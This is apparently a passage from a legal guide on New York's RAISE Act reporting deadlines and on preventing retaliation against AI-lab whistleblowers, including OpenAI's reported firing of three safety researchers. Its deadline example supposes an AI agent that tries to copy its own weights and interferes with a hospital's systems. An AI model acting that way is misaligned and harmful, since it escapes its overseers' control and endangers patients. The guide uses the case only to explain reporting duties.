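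Under the Act, a lab cannot delay the deadline by postponing a formal decision. The time limit starts with a determination "or" a reasonable belief. The text does not specify that the earlier one controls, but the reasonable-belief test would be almost pointless if a developer could wait for the later one. The Act also makes no exception for nights or weekends, so if the reviewers had reached their conclusion at 15:00 on Thursday, the limit would have ended at 15:00 on Sunday.

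The Act refers to the "frontier developer" learning facts but does not specify whose knowledge counts. New York law generally attributes to a company what its employees learn while doing their jobs, a rule the state's highest court applied in *Kirschner v. KPMG* (2010). That case concerned fraud by executives, not a reporting deadline, and DIGIT could adopt a different rule for incidents. The lab could also argue that the engineer's message showed only a damaged log, and that the lab did not have sufficient facts until Tuesday. This argument is weak if the message included the agent's attempts to copy the weights.

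The safest course is to file by 9:00 on Thursday. Even that may be too late if the engineer worked out at 20:00 on the previous Friday what had happened but didn't report it until Monday, because the 72 hours would then end at 20:00 on Monday. Staff who monitor models therefore need a phone number they can call on weekends. OpenAI's target of acknowledging misconduct reports within two business days would be too slow for this purpose. If a report arrived at 18:00 on Friday, January 15, before a holiday weekend, a company could acknowledge it on Wednesday and meet that target, but miss the 72-hour limit by two days.

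The report can be brief. DIGIT's form must ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer may file an amended report when it learns more, so it can file before it knows the cause. The report should separate confirmed facts from suspicions, since a guess stated as fact may later look like a false statement.

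The 24-hour limit for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury starts when the lab discovers that risk. If the reviewers learned at 15:00 on Tuesday that the agent was also interfering with a hospital's systems, the lab would have until 15:00 on Wednesday. If the engineer's first message had already shown the interference, the cautious deadline would be 9:00 on Tuesday, six hours before the reviewers finished. In either case, someone should call the hospital immediately.

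Davis Polk describes the 24-hour rule as a shorter version of the 72-hour limit, but the two reports can go to different places. Calling the police, for example, does not file a report in DIGIT's system. The 72-hour duty is "subject to" the 24-hour rule, which leaves some room to argue that the urgent disclosure replaces the ordinary report. A developer can avoid that dispute by making both the disclosure and the report.

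The same incident may also require a report to California, normally within 15 days of discovery. A lab that uses California's deadline for both states could file as late as January 26 and miss New York's deadline by more than a week. If the federal government adopted an equivalent reporting standard, the RAISE Act would let New York accept compliance with that standard instead.

### When to report to the state voluntarily

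Many serious problems fall outside the RAISE Act's reporting duties, including most thefts of model weights that injure nobody. The Act also doesn't generally require a developer to report that it failed to follow its framework. The lab in the testing example could finish the missing three weeks without telling anyone in government, as long as its public statements are accurate. But a large developer's next transparency report must summarize the steps it took to follow the framework, and a sentence implying a full four weeks of testing would be a new violation.

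New York has no published rule giving a RAISE Act developer a fixed benefit for reporting itself. The federal Justice Department does offer one in criminal cases. According to Debevoise, the department's whistleblower program lets a company earn a presumption that prosecutors will decline to charge it. To qualify, the company must report as soon as reasonably practicable, and no later than 120 days after receiving an internal complaint, and meet the policy's other conditions. It can qualify even if the whistleblower went to the department first. If a complaint arrives on January 11, the 120 days end on May 11, but a company that waits until May without a good reason may not have reported soon enough.

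A voluntary report to James makes most sense when the company has confirmed a violation that affected New Yorkers, or when people are still relying on a false safety claim. The company should correct any such claim before or when it reports. If investigators have only an unconfirmed allegation, an early report may contain mistakes that the company then has to explain. But the company cannot wait for certainty when people are in danger.

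DIGIT may be the better recipient for a near miss involving only a frontier model's behavior. Before filing, the company's lawyer should check whether the report would stay confidential, because the Act's exemption from New York's freedom of information law may not cover an event that the company says was not a critical safety incident. The lawyer can ask DIGIT about this without naming the incident, and can mark any trade secrets in the report. The filing should include the facts and corrective steps but not the lawyers' advice.

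## How to prevent retaliation after a report

After the lab closes its investigation, the engineer who reported the shortened tests may still have to work with the head of product releases, who may influence the engineer's next project, bonus and share of the company's chips. Section 740 lets the engineer sue over retaliation, but only after it happens. The law doesn't require a written policy or a review of later decisions about the engineer, but both can prevent some retaliation. They also give the company evidence if it has a sound reason to discipline the engineer.

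### What the policy should contain

If a policy only promises not to retaliate, managers have to guess which decisions count as retaliation. Section 740 gives examples that apply to any workplace, such as dismissal and demotion. But a researcher at an AI company can keep the same title and salary and still lose the resources needed to do the job. The policy should therefore list decisions that take away those resources, which can be retaliation or ordinary management depending on the reason.

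| Action after a report | How it can hurt the worker | What might justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting computing access | A researcher who drops from 200 chips to 8 can't finish an experiment | The whole team took the same cut |
| Removal from a project | The worker loses credit for the work and sight of the suspected danger | Managers approved the reorganization before the report |
| Cancelling equity or barring someone from a share sale | The loss may exceed a year's salary | The plan sets a condition that the company applies to everyone |
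| Ending access to unreleased models | A red-teamer can't check whether the lab fixed a flaw | The worker breached a documented security rule |
| Leaving someone out of release meetings | The worker can't object before a launch | Everyone at that level stopped attending |

The policy should also cover more people than the statute does. Section 740 may not protect a colleague who only confirms the facts to the company's own investigator, or someone punished by a manager who wrongly thinks they made a report. The policy can protect both, along with unpaid advisers. It should also bind staffing agencies and recruiters that act for the company, since the version of the statute on FindLaw covers retaliation by an employer's "agent".

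A complaint about retaliation needs its own decision-maker, who should not report to the person accused and should be able to restore someone's access the same day. The wording could be short:

> You will not lose pay, equity, computing access, projects or opportunities because you reported a possible violation of law or a safety danger, objected to it, or helped an investigation. This applies even if you were mistaken in good faith, or if we only suspect you made a report. If you think someone has retaliated against you, you can write to the retaliation officer, or to the independent director named below if your complaint concerns that officer or an executive. You do not have to tell your manager. We will reply within two business days, decide whether to restore your role or access while we investigate, and give you a written decision within 30 days.

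Those deadlines are suggestions, and a small company may need longer ones that it can meet. The policy should also mention Section 740's two-year time limit for suing, because an internal complaint probably does not pause it.

### The workplace notice and manager training

The state provides a three-page form, LS 740, for the notice that Section 740 requires. The New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* reproduces the statute in full and still matches the text in force in 2026. Employers have to post the form on the wall even if it is on the company intranet. Since December 2022, Section 201 of the Labor Law has also required them to make mandatory workplace posters available online or by email and to tell staff where to find them.

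Few engineers will read three pages of statute posted at work, so a company could attach a one-page summary, as long as it includes the duty to tell a supervisor and the exceptions to that duty.

Debevoise recommends training managers at every level to respond to concerns about unsafe AI. AI companies should also train employees who aren't managers but control something valuable, such as the engineer who allocates chips, the security staff who can disable an account, and the administrator of the equity plan.

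Recognizing a report may be the hardest skill to teach managers, because workers rarely call themselves whistleblowers. "I'm not comfortable putting my name on this test summary" can be a protected refusal. Training could show managers that message and ask them to reply. In a good reply, the manager thanks the worker, asks what is wrong with the summary and promises to pass the concern on the same day. A manager who replies "let's not put this in writing" creates evidence against the company.

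Managers should also learn what to do when a report makes them angry. A manager accused of hiding test results may believe the accusation is unfair, but still has to leave decisions about the accuser's pay to someone else.

### Reviewing decisions about someone who has reported

Any decision to dismiss or demote a worker who has reported, or to remove their access, should first be reviewed by someone outside their chain of command. Human resources can't flag a decision for this review without knowing who reported, but Debevoise advises investigators who know a whistleblower's identity not to share it, because sharing it raises the risk of retaliation and can taint the investigation.

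Companies can send every proposed dismissal, demotion and unusual loss of access to a compliance officer who holds the confidential list of whistleblowers. The officer reviews any decision that affects someone on the list, without telling the manager why. If a report is anonymous, the officer has no name to check and should review every such decision in the affected team.

The statute doesn't limit how long after a report an action can count as retaliation. A company might therefore review decisions about the person who reported for at least a year and through the next round of promotions and equity grants. The reviewer should work through five steps and keep a dated record of each.

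1. **Find out who knew.** List everyone who proposed, influenced or approved the decision, and ask what each knew or suspected about the report. A signature from an executive who knew nothing may not be enough. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a case about discrimination against military reservists, the US Supreme Court held that a hospital could be liable when biased supervisors' accusations led an executive to fire someone.

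2. **Separate earlier evidence from later evidence.** Look for dated reviews, warnings and security logs from before the report. The relevant date is that of the worker's first complaint, which may have been a remark to a manager months before the formal one.

3. **Compare similar cases.** Find others who broke the same rule or missed the same target. If six engineers kept code on personal laptops and the company fired only the one who had reported, it needs a convincing reason for the difference.

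4. **Hear the worker's answer.** Describe each allegation specifically enough for the worker to respond to it. An IT record or an old approval may clear up the matter in an hour.

5. **Choose who signs off.** The person should be able to refuse, and should have no stake in the original report. A company could require an employment lawyer's advice before any dismissal, and an independent director's approval if the report concerned the chief executive. The signer should write down the reason before the company acts, and the worker should receive the same reason in writing. An explanation that changes later can look like a cover story.

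Some threats require action before the company can complete the five steps. If someone is copying model weights to an outside server, security staff should cut off that person's access immediately and call a lawyer. The company should keep paying the worker and begin the review the next day, so that an emergency suspension doesn't become a dismissal without review.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

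OpenAI's firing of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang shows how much a reviewer would need to establish. The Wall Street Journal first reported the firings on October 1, 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI asked to examine it. Wang was a program manager on the safety team (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

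OpenAI first said its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", as CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reported. On October 9 the company added that they had broken "clear policies" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations, but it gave no specific reasons and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face attack.

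Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI suspected a leak of model designs to an outside expert over the messaging app Signal. The firings followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, so the company had reason to worry about security. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the research group Redwood Research. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

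Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They write that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented, that the company was still developing its policies as the work went on, and that Korbak tried to follow the rules as they then stood. Balesni was working on agreements between companies to ensure that advanced models can still be monitored. By their account, he coordinated with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang says she had asked IT to remove her access to the executive's email before she accidentally opened the message.

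The three also deny leaking a story about OpenAI's model designs to the news site The Information. They had heard another allegation, about a shared board-level memo, only as a rumor, and they say OpenAI never raised it with them. Korbak said on social media that OpenAI gave him its reason verbally, not in writing, and that the reason was how he had communicated with METR.

The two accounts conflict on motive, but much of the dispute concerns facts that documents could settle.

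| What a reviewer would need to know | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Whether any of the three had raised a protected concern, and which decision-makers knew | Emails, meeting notes and complaints from before the leak investigation |
| What each person shared, and with whom | The documents sent, their originals and the recipients' copies |
| Which rules applied on each date | Dated policies, managers' approvals and the terms of METR's access |
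| How OpenAI treated other staff | Cases involving disappearing messages, leftover email access or contact with outside evaluators |
| Who decided, and on what evidence | A separate written decision for each person, with any response |

The three cases need separate decisions because the alleged conduct ranges from accidentally opening an executive's email to sending model designs to an outsider. Evidence against one researcher proves little about the other two. The reviewer would also need to know where each researcher worked, since one based in California might have to rely on that state's laws instead of Section 740.

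Talking to METR would not by itself count as a report under Section 740, because METR is not a public body, though an earlier objection to a supervisor might. Without such an objection, the firings could still be unfair, but a Section 740 claim would be difficult. If a researcher had objected, the reviewer would have to ask whether the company would have fired an employee who sent the same messages but had never objected.

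The disappearing messages make both accounts harder to verify. They may have contained proof of a leak or proof that the conversations were harmless, and using a disappearing-message setting doesn't by itself establish either. It matters more whether OpenAI had told staff to keep work messages and whether it had disciplined others who didn't.

Twenty House Democrats pressed OpenAI on some of these points in a letter dated October 29. According to Constantin, they asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. One possible comparison is Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024. By his own account, which the blogger thezvi relayed in *OpenAI #8*, he had shared a safety document with outside researchers after checking it for sensitive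 material. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal. Before drawing any comparison, a reviewer would need the files on his case and on others where staff shared documents and kept their jobs.

One recommendation from Korbak and colleagues was that OpenAI set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Other companies can do the same without deciding who is right. A usable rule would list the approved contacts, the documents those contacts may see, the messaging tools staff may use and the person who answers questions on weekends. It should also include the date of each change, so that nobody judges what an employee did in August by a rule adopted in October.

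### Whether a report can shield misconduct

Section 740 gives an employer a defense if it acted for a reason other than the employee's report, so someone who expects to be fired cannot rule that out by filing one.

A company that punishes a worker after a report needs credible evidence of its reason. Federal courts in New York generally handle retaliation claims in three stages. The worker first shows some link between the report and the punishment. The employer then gives a lawful reason, and the worker can try to show that the reason is a pretext. A bad motive for reporting, such as dislike of a manager, does not defeat the claim by itself, because the statutory test is whether the worker's belief was reasonable.

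#### Poor reviews before the report

Suppose an engineer receives poor reviews in March and June, and the company sets a 90-day improvement plan that ends on September 30. On September 20, the engineer reports a skipped safety test. The company can continue the plan. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), a discrimination case, the US Supreme Court held that an employer may go ahead with a transfer it was already considering when it learned of a complaint.

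However, the reviewer should read the old reviews closely. If the March review criticized the engineer for "slowing down launches", the review may have been retaliation for an earlier objection to unsafe testing. In that case, the protected conduct came before the poor review. The company should also keep the plan's original targets and have someone other than the accused manager judge the last ten days. If the engineer meets the targets, firing them would be very hard to explain.

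#### Copied confidential files

The case is harder if the engineer copied the two-page test schedule along with 3,000 other files, including customer records and training code, on the same evening. The text of Section 740 does not address taking documents. The trade secret immunity may cover giving the schedule to James, but it does not give the engineer a general right to keep the other files.

In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), a discrimination case, a federal appeals court considered how an employee got the documents she handed over, who received them, what they contained, why she disclosed them, what the company's privacy policy required and whether she could have preserved the evidence another way. She lost, partly because the documents had little to do with her original claim. New York courts don't have to apply this test to Section 740 claims, but a reviewer can ask the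 same questions.

The company should treat the schedule separately from the customer records and code. It can ask the engineer's lawyer to secure or return the records and code, without asking whether the engineer has contacted an authority. It should not demand that anyone delete the schedule, which may be evidence. If the engineer opened only folders they normally used and sent nothing unrelated to the report outside the company, a warning may be enough. If they broke into a restricted system or offered the code to a competitor, the company has a strong reason to fire them, provided it would fire anyone else for the same thing.

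### When a company wants to identify an anonymous source

An AI company has unusually good tools for identifying a whistleblower. It could ask a model to compare an anonymous complaint with years of workplace messages and rank the likely authors, or search access logs for everyone who opened the test schedule. In Outten & Golden's *Why Whistleblowers Should be Wary of AI* (2026), a lawyer who represents whistleblowers warns that AI makes it much easier to go through every email, keystroke and website visit.

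Section 740 does not expressly ban trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. But if the search succeeds, managers know who made the report, which a worker claiming retaliation would otherwise have to prove. The company loses any defense it may have had that nobody knew, and it has to explain every later decision about that person. A wrong match puts an uninvolved colleague at risk. British regulators fined Barclays' chief executive, Jes Staley, about £642,000 over the bank's search for an anonymous letter writer.

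Section 52-c of New York's Civil Rights Law also requires private employers that monitor workers' email, phone or internet use to give them written notice when they are hired. The Attorney General enforces that law, with penalties of $500 for a first offense, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 for each later one. The penalties are small, but a company that monitors workers without notice to find out who reported a violation to James could commit another violation that she can enforce. Proper notice would satisfy Section 52-c but would not make a search for a whistleblower any safer under Section 740.

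Personal phones are riskier to inspect. Since March 2024, Section 201-i of the Labor Law has limited when employers can make workers open personal accounts in front of them. It covers only accounts used exclusively for personal purposes, so a Signal account that an engineer also uses for work may fall outside it. A company should get legal advice before asking for access, and a worker's consent is hardly voluntary if they could lose their job for refusing.

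An engineer at a company that sells a chatbot may use it at home to draft a complaint, leaving the text in the company's customer logs. The policy should forbid staff to search those logs, or any other product data, to identify a whistleblower. It should also forbid traps, such as giving each member of a team a slightly different memo to see which version reaches the Attorney General.

A company can still investigate a real theft. If logs show that someone copied model weights, security staff can trace the copying even if an anonymous report arrived the same week. They should base the search on the theft, such as who exported the weight files on May 4, and not on the report's wording, subject or likely author. A lawyer and the compliance officer should approve the search in advance, and the company should log every query. If investigators identify the whistleblower by accident, they should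 tell only the compliance officer and take no part in later decisions about that person's job.
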